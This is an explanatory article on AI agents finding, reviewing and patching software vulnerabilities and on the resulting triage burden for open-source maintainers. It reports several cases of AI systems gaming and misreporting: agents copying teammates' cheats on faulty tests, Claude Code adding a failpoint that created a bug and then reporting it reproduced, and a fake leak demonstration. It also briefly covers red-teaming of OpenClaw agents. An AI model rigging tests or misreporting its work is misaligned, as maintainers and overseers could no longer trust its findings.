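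Models also tend to agree with what they are shown. Agarwal cites work by Jain and colleagues in which model judges accepted 96% of valid answers but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Those judges were not reviewing security flaws, but a reviewer with the same rates would be of little use in an audit. If 20 of 100 candidate flaws were real, it would accept about 19 of them along with more than 60 of the 80 false ones, so the share that were real would rise from 20% to about 24% at best.

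### Reviewers told to refute the claim

Another approach is to tell the reviewer to prove the claim wrong. In *The Bug Bounty Singularity: Our Hackbot*, Joseph Thacker and JD describe doing this with a "hackbot" that looks for flaws in web applications. According to a summary by PentesterLab (2026), about 80% of the bot's raw findings were false positives. Adding an agent whose only job was to disprove findings reduced this to about 60%.

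The improvement is larger than it sounds. If the refuting agent kept all 20 real flaws in a list of 100, a false positive rate of 60% means it removed 50 of the 80 false ones. But the rate would also be 60% if the agent kept only 10 real flaws and 15 false ones, so it does not measure how many real flaws the extra check removed.

Companies that received the bot's reports were much less likely to dismiss them. Of 126 reported vulnerabilities, they closed only 14 as informative or not applicable. Another 35 were duplicates, and the other 77 were accepted or still in triage. Thacker and JD therefore probably filtered the findings further before sending them.

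Agarwal included refutation in a longer procedure, developed over 31 days of work on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the text of the C++ standard. Agents first searched separate parts of each target. Each agent started from different background material, such as past flaws or a list of recently edited code, and had to explain why the candidate flaws it found might not be exploitable. The candidates then went through four stages.

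| Stage | Reviewers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues for the flaw and two argue against it | An objection based on the code is enough to reject the claim |
| B | Two agents argue for it and three against, one of them a more capable model | Some reviewers see a full summary, while others see only the claim |
| C | Agents that run the program | The flaw has to appear in practice, and reviewers reassess its severity |
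| D | At least one agent from a different model family | The agent reviews a short summary and the relevant places in the code |

In stage A, the opposing agents do not see the argument that the flaw is real, so they cannot adopt its reasoning. A person reviews the findings that survive all four stages and can overrule a rejection.

The procedure rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%. Agarwal estimates that stage A rejected 63% of all candidates and stage B rejected 42% of the rest, which accounts for nearly all the rejections. Adding the roughly five candidates rejected at stage D brings the total slightly above 135, because Agarwal assigned many of the rejections to stages afterwards and merged several rounds of searching. On two projects that used the finished procedure, the image-colour library lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, it rejected 25 of 30 candidates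 (83%).

The outcomes of the candidates that passed the filter are better evidence of its accuracy than its high rejection rate, because a filter that rejected four in five candidates at random would have a similar rate. Of the roughly 36 that passed, four became CVE records: two in libfuse (a library for building file systems), one in lcms2 and one in the encryption library OpenSSL. Developers also merged eight other security-related fixes. Together, these make up about a third of the candidates that passed, and some of the others were still under review.

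Agarwal did not rerun the procedure with individual stages removed, so the results do not show which stages matter most. One experienced person ran the whole campaign and changed the rules along the way. The reviewers rejected candidates from separate searches of Chrome's JavaScript engine and of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents.

### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Agarwal made the practical test in stage C compulsory after an early failure. More than 80 agents had searched OpenSSL and reported a medium-severity padding oracle in its code for encrypted messages. A padding oracle is a flaw where a program reacts differently to different kinds of damaged message, and an attacker can gradually work out a secret from those reactions.

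All ten agents assigned to the claim, including a more capable arbiter, confirmed it. Elsewhere in the paper, Agarwal writes that all 80 or more agents agreed the flaw was real, including reviewers told to attack the claim. The detailed account includes only the ten confirmations, so ten is the safer number.

Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two of them used a wrong key, and OpenSSL returned the same value both times. An attacker would have seen no difference, so the flaw did not exist.

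The agents had all assumed that correctly formatted padding (the filler in a message) meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key to the message's contents. This is true of the original message, but an altered message with correctly formatted padding gives a wrong key. That key fails the next check, and the result looks the same as for bad padding. A reviewer told to attack the claim could still miss this if it made the same assumption.

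Ten endorsements would be strong evidence if the reviewers made their mistakes independently. Suppose 20% of candidate findings are real, and each reviewer endorses 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. The table shows how often a finding endorsed by all ten reviewers would be false.

| How the reviewers make mistakes | Share of unanimously endorsed claims that are false |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 1 in 15,000 |
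| Independently, except that 1% of false claims fool all of them | About 1 in 10 |
| Always together | 57% |

Even rare shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of having ten reviewers.

Shared mistakes are common even between different models. Agarwal cites research by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, and that the errors of more capable models were more correlated. In the wolfSSL search, three agents read the same specification and all put a set of bytes in the same wrong order. A more capable reviewer that had not seen their work noticed the error.

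### Do agents in a team check one another?

The OpenSSL reviewers relied on reasoning alone when they could have run a test. Research on software teams suggests that agents may also test less when they share a task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

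With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the remaining two. Because the goals conflicted, a lower score could reflect either a choice to save money or a mistake.

The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover that it harmed patients, and try to fix the harm once they found it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The evidence was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. The gap for Mythos Preview was only three points, and the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for just one of the five models.

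Srinivasan and colleagues found that asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable solution combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any file. A security swarm might similarly make one agent responsible for running every proof of concept. This is an analogy, since the study did not examine security audits and used only Claude models.

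Agents can also learn to cheat from work that a reviewer has rejected. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed, and told them not to write code just to pass it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, then cheated themselves.

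Mistakenly approving a cheat was much worse. In another experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If a swarm's arbiter accepted a rigged proof of concept, other agents might copy the method. Even an arbiter that rejected nearly every rigged proof might receive more of them if the rejected ones stayed visible on a shared forum.

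Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after a second. But once the shared record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid's experiments all used programming problems, so they don't show how often agents cheat in audits.

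### A different model as reviewer

A reviewer from another model family may not share the first model's mistakes. In Agarwal's campaign, this cross-model review rejected about five candidates that had passed the earlier stages. On libfuse, OpenAI's Codex found errors in three of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and it found three bugs the agents had missed.

These numbers are small, and different models can still make the same mistakes, as in Echo's study. Engineers had a similar problem when they asked separate teams of people to write the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. Agarwal notes that a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson cast doubt on that idea.

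### When a demonstration is wrong

A proof of concept lets a checker observe the flaw instead of relying on an argument, but an agent can produce a false demonstration. Felsing (2026), in *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, describes an example from the database company Materialize. Claude Code was supposed to verify a suspected bug, but it added a failpoint, an artificial fault for testing, that completely changed the order of the program's steps. This change created the bug, and Claude Code then reported the bug as reproduced.

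Agarwal had a similar problem with a supposed leak of secret data in wolfSSL. The proof of concept detected a value it had calculated itself and reported it as a leak. A checker can catch the Materialize mistake by running the proof of concept on an unmodified copy of the program. To catch the wolfSSL mistake, the checker could remove the suspected leak and run the proof of concept again. If the proof of concept still reports success, it is not measuring the leak.

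A real crash may also be harmless in practice. PentesterLab describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber crashed the compression library zlib. The model concluded that the crash could happen only if the program using zlib created an unrealistic state. An attacker was therefore unlikely to be able to cause it.

Failing to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. In another case at Materialize, Claude Code could not reproduce a real bug and was about to give up. Felsing, who was following the session, noticed Claude Code's mistake and worked with the agent until they could reproduce the bug reliably.

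### Real flaws that a strict filter discards

Agents that are told to refute claims can also reject real flaws. In lcms2, Agarwal's agents found an integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for its storage. The reviewing agents unanimously rejected it on the grounds that triggering it would require a file of at least 174 MB, too large for an attacker to plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways the flaw might matter, found that 4.8 KB was enough. The flaw later received a CVE record.

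A person had to override the reviewers' verdict to recover this flaw. Agarwal did not measure recall, so the number of other real flaws among the rejected candidates is unknown. If 5% of the 135 rejections were mistaken, the filter would have discarded about seven real flaws, compared with the 12 that led to CVE records or merged fixes. An auditor could estimate how many were lost by having experts check a random sample of rejected candidates, as in the study of agent skills.

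### Checks by experts and maintainers

GitHub Security Lab uses AI agents to search for flaws but has a researcher check every report before sending it. The lab's Peter Stöckli told Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, that each report includes a proof of concept showing the flaw and its impact. Researchers usually send reports from their own accounts so that maintainers know whom to ask. The researchers also help write and test the fix.

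Stöckli believes this combination contributes to the lab's fix rate of 95%. The rate for Anthropic's reports is 12%, but GitHub's researchers help with repairs, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two auditors' precision. GitHub's rate also covers only the reports its researchers sent, so it does not show how many real flaws they discarded.

At Materialize, Felsing also verifies every issue by hand. Some issues need only a database query that returns a visibly wrong answer. Others require a new test, which Felsing develops with the model, using the company's existing test software. Felsing fears that letting a model open bug reports automatically would greatly increase false positives.

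An expert also has to judge whether the program is meant to behave as it does. A library function that executes commands, for example, may be designed to do so. Experts can get this wrong when they do not know the project well. According to Stöckli, GitHub's agents record the intended use of a program's components before looking for flaws.

Maintainers are usually better placed to know what the developers intended. Agarwal reports that several agents confirmed a supposed defect in the C++ standard that was a deliberate design choice. The choice was recorded only in the list of changes between two versions of a proposal. Someone involved in the decision could have settled the question quickly.

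Maintainers may accept a fix without agreeing on how serious the flaw was. OpenSSL's developers merged one of Agarwal's fixes as a security fix but didn't issue a CVE record, because nobody had identified a way to trigger the problem remotely. The CVE status of two of the merged wolfSSL fixes is disputed.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It usually shows that a type of flaw is absent, so any candidate finding that contradicts it must be false. A failed proof attempt can also expose a real flaw.

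These proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, each of which checks one entry point of a library for crashes. Claude then proved that no input within a set limit could cause the crashes those tests check for.

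EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 MB to one of 239 entry points, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the developers built into the code). The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

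These proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the project's total at a billion. The proof checker, Rocq, verifies every step, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to examine what the proofs state and assume.

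While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a memory overrun in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If a library needed a fix, the proof presumably covers only the repaired code.

The choice of processor is another limit, because a compiler produces different machine code for each type. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that x86 processors, which run many of the world's servers, are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more widely used. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof of how a complete x86 program of its kind runs on Linux.

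A flaw can also be in software that the proof assumes is correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been formally verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The fuzzing uncovered a memory overrun in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

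Proofs are also only as useful as the properties people choose to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of the company's toolkit for building agents. The work led to 16 sets of proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method very effective at finding them, but note that it does not establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

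For the hypothetical model server, a proof that the delete function never crashes would be valid even if any user could delete any model. To rule that out, the maintainers would have to specify that only administrators may delete models, and the proof would have to cover every route from a network request to the delete function. The proof would then fail at the route that lacks a permission check.

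## What triage and repair cost

Checking a list of suspected flaws can cost hundreds of times as much as producing it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells application security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, checking them cost $128,000 in security engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. That figure does not include repairs.

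Contrast Security has an interest in making unfiltered AI scans look expensive, but open-source projects have the same problem. Spending more on computing can produce more findings within hours, but not more people who know the code well enough to judge them. According to CNCF, some projects have received so many findings that they are completely stuck at triage. Kubernetes, which has more sophisticated procedures, is also starting to get stuck at the next stage, developing and releasing fixes.

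### How many hours one real flaw takes

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gives a rough estimate of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time per report, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. CNCF and Stenberg both say a report can take days. Robinson also said that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, while some now receive hundreds at once.

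If checking a report takes *h* hours and a share *p* of the reports are valid, a maintainer spends an average of *h* ÷ *p* hours per valid report. The table applies Robinson's range to four groups of reports.

| Reports | Share valid | Hours of checking per valid report |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to curl in 2025 | 5% | 40 to 160 |
| Sent to curl by Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 18 to 72 |
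| Sent to curl in spring 2026 | 15% | 13 to 53 |
| Reviewed by Anthropic's outside firms | 94% | 2 to 8.5 |

The comparison is only illustrative, because the rates come from different streams of reports and the rows define "valid" differently. The curl rows count vulnerabilities that the maintainers accepted, while the last row counts any flaw that a security firm judged real. If ordinary bugs also counted as valid, the scanner's findings in curl would take 2.2 to 8.8 hours each, almost the same as in the last row.

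If half of the valid reports repeat known flaws, the time spent per new flaw doubles, to between 4 and 17 hours in the last row. The real increase may be smaller, since recognising a duplicate can be quicker than checking a new report.

The calculation also assumes that good and bad reports take equally long to check. Stenberg says in his slides that higher-quality reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist, but deciding whether an attacker could use a real bug is harder.

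Higher precision reduces the checking time per real flaw, but it does not lower the total workload. At Robinson's rate, checking seven reports a week takes 14 to 56 hours, no matter how many are valid. If all seven are valid, the maintainer also has seven repairs to make.

### curl before and after its bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people for reporting real security flaws. The curl project started one in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote when announcing the end of the bounty.

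In 2025, language models made it easy to write a convincing report without finding a flaw. One report in Stenberg's slides describes a crash in a nonexistent function, with an invented debugging session as evidence. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of that year's reports were legitimate, down from about 15% in 2024.

Each report still needed an answer. In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four a week. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing one took hours to days and usually involved several members of a seven-person team. At those rates, the team would have confirmed a vulnerability only about once every five to seven weeks.

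The curl project ended its bounty on January 31, 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform that manages bounty programmes, to GitHub, and the number of reports fell sharply. But GitHub did not let the team publish rejected reports or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the comments. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move to GitHub a mistake. On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

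The reports also resumed, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that false reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, and many more of the rest described real bugs. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

The models had improved at about the same time as curl stopped paying for bug reports. Better models were probably an important cause, since people from 27 other projects told Stenberg in a poll, which he called unscientific, that they saw the same trend. But money may also have mattered. In March, submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform for paid bug reports, more than quadrupled within three weeks, and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says most of them were false or poor.

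The better reports increased curl's workload. The project received 18 reports on one day in May, according to Stenberg's weekly email of May 18, 2026. Two years earlier, it had taken two months to receive that many. By the end of May, the project had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities to announce in its next release, with about half of the release cycle left.

In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost every day on these reports. Each one required verifying the claim and judging its importance. A real flaw then needed a patch, a search for when the mistake had entered the code, and an advisory. Stenberg, who usually works 50 hours a week, was working more and was worried about the rest of the team.

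The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). It made an exception for customers with paid support contracts, but anyone else with an emergency had to wait until August.

Curl continued to receive many reports after the break. In October, it published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, and its maintainers prepared 55 patches for three older versions, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 16, 2026. Soon afterwards, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days. At Robinson's rate, checking ten reports would take 20 to 80 hours, far more than one person could work in a day.

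Some people advised Stenberg to ignore reports written with AI. Stenberg (2026) replied in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent and most were accurate. Ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. By mid-November, for example, Anthropic had reported a high-severity vulnerability in curl. As of May, curl's most recent high-severity flaw dated from October 2023.

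### Programmes that stopped paying

Other projects have also stopped paying for reports. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which several large software companies fund, had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in widely used open-source software. Four-fifths of the money went to people who found flaws and one-fifth to repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions because AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them.

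The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Node.js still accepts reports, but the volunteer project has no budget of its own for a bounty, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (August 2026), a Node.js maintainer described having 20 to 40 reports to triage each week, almost all written by AI. There were usually three to five duplicates as well. At Robinson's rate, that many reports would take one person 40 to 320 hours a week, so this maintainer must spend much less time on many of them. Some are easy to judge because they describe behaviour clearly outside the project's threat model, but the maintainer still has to explain the rejection, often to an AI agent that keeps arguing.

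The rewards themselves can also become too expensive. TYPO3, which makes software for managing websites, ended its public bounty in September after using up its budget for 2026. It had already stopped paying for add-on flaws in May.

### Real findings and the people who repair them

Accurate reports can overwhelm maintainers too, so some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure counts elapsed time rather than hours of work. In May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity.

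Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says that customers of Claude Security, its commercial scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one is not limited to serious flaws. Still, a company can assign paid staff to repairs and does not have to coordinate with volunteers.

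A company may also decide that getting more reports is worth the extra work. Okta, which sells login software, ran four scanning procedures with two models on hundreds of its code repositories. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) says the company accepted duplicates, more triage work and possibly more false positives because different procedures tended to find different types of flaw. When an outside researcher does the same to a volunteer project, the maintainers have to do the extra work.

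According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Publishing the fix takes more work. In early December, curl's maintainers were preparing 19 advisories for one release and adapting 43 patches for older versions.

### Can AI write the patches?

If AI could reliably repair the flaws it finds, maintainers would have less work. Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password tested AI repair on six flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, the AI development framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official patches in training.

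noze's *Model-generated patches* reports results for 6,080 patches written by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In some attempts, the model had to write a patch in one go. In others, it could revise its work with help from a validator or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and background information, some of which was incomplete or wrong. They generated 6,480 patches in total but excluded attempts in which the model had tried to look up the official fix.

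| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the successful patches were fragile, meaning they blocked the known demonstration of the flaw without removing its cause, so a slightly different attack might still work. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told eSecurityPlanet (*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*) that in one of the study's scenarios, only about 17% of patches were left after the team removed the fragile ones.

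SecurityBrief UK reports that patches cost an average of $2.11 per attempt with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including validation. At a success rate of 26%, a good patch would cost roughly $8 to $11. But a maintainer would have to examine about four patches to find it, and a fragile patch can pass the project's tests. AI would then save some of the work of writing patches but add work checking them.

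The exact percentages are uncertain because the models also did most of the grading. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a new session, the other model also graded it, and the researchers averaged the results. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed. The flyingpenguin blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) calls the findings false, arguing that by the paper's own account, the grading missed most of the defects it was supposed to catch. If so, the 26% is unreliable and probably too high, since missed defects make bad patches look good.

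There are better reasons to expect higher success rates in ordinary use. Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose official patches changed several files, functions or routes through the code, but many flaws need only a small fix. Some of their instructions contained errors that a careful maintainer would avoid. Both models have more capable successors.

Models did somewhat better in *cve bench* (giovannigatti, 2026), which asked five of them to fix 20 published flaws. The best model succeeded in 50% of attempts overall and 60% under the most favourable conditions. The first scores were too low because five of the security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected ones. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points. Automatic grading can therefore underestimate AI patches as well as overestimate them.

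Evidence from live projects is weaker but more encouraging. Several of the patches Anthropic's scanner proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but *curl on OSS-Scanner* says a person more often had to study the long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the 45 findings arrived, the maintainers had not dealt with 11 of the 41 real problems. The 2,100 patches by Claude Security's customers suggest that companies find AI repairs useful, but Anthropic does not report how many were complete or how much review they needed.

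### Requiring a working demonstration

CNCF advises projects to give low priority to any report without a proof of concept. This moves some of the work from the maintainer to the person sending the report. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of security impact for reports about its own products, according to Help Net Security. GitHub also said it would close reports in categories it had already ruled out, which could harm the sender's reputation on HackerOne.

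The requirement was not enough for GitHub, which split its bounty programme into a public scheme and a private one in July, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Slow reviews also hurt researchers with a good record. Shubham Shah, a security researcher, complained that programmes now treated experienced contributors like people with no credibility, and no longer expected to keep sending original research to some of them.

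A proof of concept can help show whether a reported flaw exists, but it is less useful for judging whether a real bug matters. Stenberg notes that writing a proof of concept used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Anthropic's 45 findings in curl came with programs to reproduce them, but 36 were ordinary bugs, and requiring such programs would have removed few of those.

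### Publishing the threat model

A published threat model can help with this second problem. CNCF recommends listing common false findings in it, requiring reporters to check their findings against it, and updating the list as new kinds of unhelpful report appear. AI scanners can read the document before they search.

There is little direct evidence that publishing a threat model reduces the number of reports. The Node.js maintainer still receives many that a quick reading of the project's threat model would have ruled out, so publishing one is not enough if reporters ignore it.

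Projects are also limited in which reports they can dismiss. The curl team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if curl refused to give a real vulnerability a CVE record, another organisation could issue one through the CVE Program's appeals process. The team has instead raised its standard for low severity.

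### Using AI for triage

CNCF suggests using AI for triage in two steps. An AI model first compares reports with the threat model and quickly removes those that are out of scope. An agent then tries to reproduce the rest. HackerOne, which released AI triage tools in 2026, also advises keeping people involved.

The Node.js maintainer already works with an agent that loads each report from HackerOne. The maintainer challenges the agent's conclusions until it either explains at length why the report is invalid or makes a convincing case that the flaw is real. The maintainer has accepted false positives before and now prefers to push back too hard. This reduces unnecessary work but could also lead the maintainer to reject real flaws.

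Neither CNCF nor the maintainer gives figures for how often AI triage is right, but in the study of agent skills, the model tested as a reviewer rejected more than a third of the real flaws. AI triage is safer for ordering the queue than for closing reports, because maintainers can still get to a flaw near the bottom of the queue later.

### Sharing the work in public

Since October 26, curl has asked people to post reports of low and medium severity in its public GitHub issue tracker. Reports of high or critical severity stay private, but more than 90% of reports over the last few years have fallen below that level. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how a maintainer labels each new report for assessment and anyone can then comment on whether it is a vulnerability. The Linux kernel project goes further by treating any bug found with AI as public.

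Stenberg expects public handling to spread the work of each report among more people, not to reduce it. Public handling gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before a fix is available. Bressers (2026) recommends in *Dear Open Source Developers* that other projects adopt similar policies to relieve some of the pressure.

The early results are encouraging. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of November 21, 2026 that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year. He thinks the public reports have given newcomers more opportunities to help. Volunteers, many of whom use AI, have been returning with proposed fixes.

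The policy cannot account for all of the extra help, because AI-assisted contributions were already rising steeply before it began. Some of these contributions were poor, and in October curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's code. Despite the extra help, a backlog remained on December 5, when the team postponed work on another 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic's scanner until after curl's next release.

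### Paying people to check and repair

CNCF asks companies to pay for professional triage or to give their own experts time to work on open-source projects. Stenberg wants more companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which already let some curl developers work on the project full time. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process reports.

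Paid triage saves maintainers more time when fewer of the incoming reports are valid. If five of 100 reports are valid, a perfect triage team would spare the maintainers the other 95, or 190 to 760 hours of work at Robinson's rate of two to eight hours per report. If 94 are valid, it would spare them only six reports, or 12 to 48 hours. The team could also save time in the second case by merging duplicates and correcting severity ratings, but most of the reported flaws would still need repairs.

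The work of Anthropic's six outside firms illustrates the second case. The firms confirmed nearly all the findings they reviewed, but maintainers have patched few of the flaws Anthropic has reported. GitHub Security Lab, whose researchers also help with repairs, has a much higher fix rate. The two groups of reports differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that money for accurate auditing would often do more good if it also paid for repairs.

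## What has been found in AI systems themselves

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices and instruct through messaging apps. It can run commands, open files and use its owner's accounts, so a flaw in it may expose everything the owner has given it access to. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 GitHub stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The project has received more than a thousand security reports and has published how many it accepted.

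### How OpenClaw judged 1,309 reports

In the conference talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger counted 1,142 security advisories for OpenClaw, which was then five months old. Most of these were private reports, which GitHub counts together with public notices. The project had published about 469 of the advisories and closed 60%. Steinberger gave an average of 16.6 a day, which implies that they arrived over about 69 days rather than the full five months.

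A later post by Steinberger on OpenClaw's website gives a fuller count, covering January 10 to April 30, 2026.

| | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published as advisories | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The maintainers published 42% of the 1,281 reports they had published or closed. This is a rough estimate of precision across everyone who submitted reports, as judged by the maintainers. The post does not separate AI auditors' reports from other people's, so it does not show the precision of AI auditors alone. In the talk, Steinberger said that many reports appeared to come from agents but gave no number.

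The 746 closed reports may also include duplicates and ordinary bugs, which made up most of the reports from Anthropic's scanner that curl's maintainers rejected. OpenClaw has not published a breakdown, so the share of its reports that described no real problem could be well below 57%.

The maintainers were judging their own software, so they had a reason to judge reports strictly. An outside check of a different set of reports gave a similar result. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 358 public issues with a security label in OpenClaw's repository and kept the 180, about half, that described a concrete security concern. This standard was easier to meet because the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the problems.

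Reports marked critical were much less likely to be valid than the rest, but in Anthropic's scans, serious findings were more likely to be valid than low-rated ones. The difference is probably because OpenClaw is meant to run commands, while in most other programs, letting outside text run commands would be among the worst possible flaws. OpenClaw's post lists typical false reports: that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, and that a mode already labelled dangerous is unsafe.

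### Why AI systems are hard to audit

An auditor can therefore report code execution on an agent platform as a flaw only if it shows that the platform ran code for someone who had no right to ask, or after the owner had forbidden it. Model files raise the same difficulty because some formats can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file, so loading a stranger's model can mean running a stranger's program. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the project promised to load such files safely or told users to load only files they trust.

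AI auditors often get such questions wrong in other software too. Trail of Bits, a security company that audits open-source projects, quotes a maintainer who found that AI-generated reports from other sources were typically right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. That mistake is likely to invalidate more reports on agent platforms, where many dangerous actions are intended.

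Permissions also depend on how people set up the software. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, and anyone else who can instruct the agent gets the same access to its tools. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, reports that twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access and run them without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. If so, the failures were real in that setup but are poor evidence about a normal installation.

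However, many people do not keep OpenClaw private. *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, an article by Fort for the security company AISLE, cites research that found more than 42,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the public internet. Companies also use OpenClaw with many users, so a flaw that cannot harm one person with a laptop may be serious for a company.

This makes it hard to agree on how severe a flaw is. In the talk, Steinberger described a flaw that let a device with reduced permissions gain more. It received the highest possible severity score, but Steinberger argued that the score exaggerated the danger because hardly anyone used reduced permissions. The project has still done a lot of work against threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most users never face. Some of these changes took features away from ordinary users. GitHub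 reports that tighter restrictions on what the agent could reach brought complaints, while looser ones could lead to security incidents.

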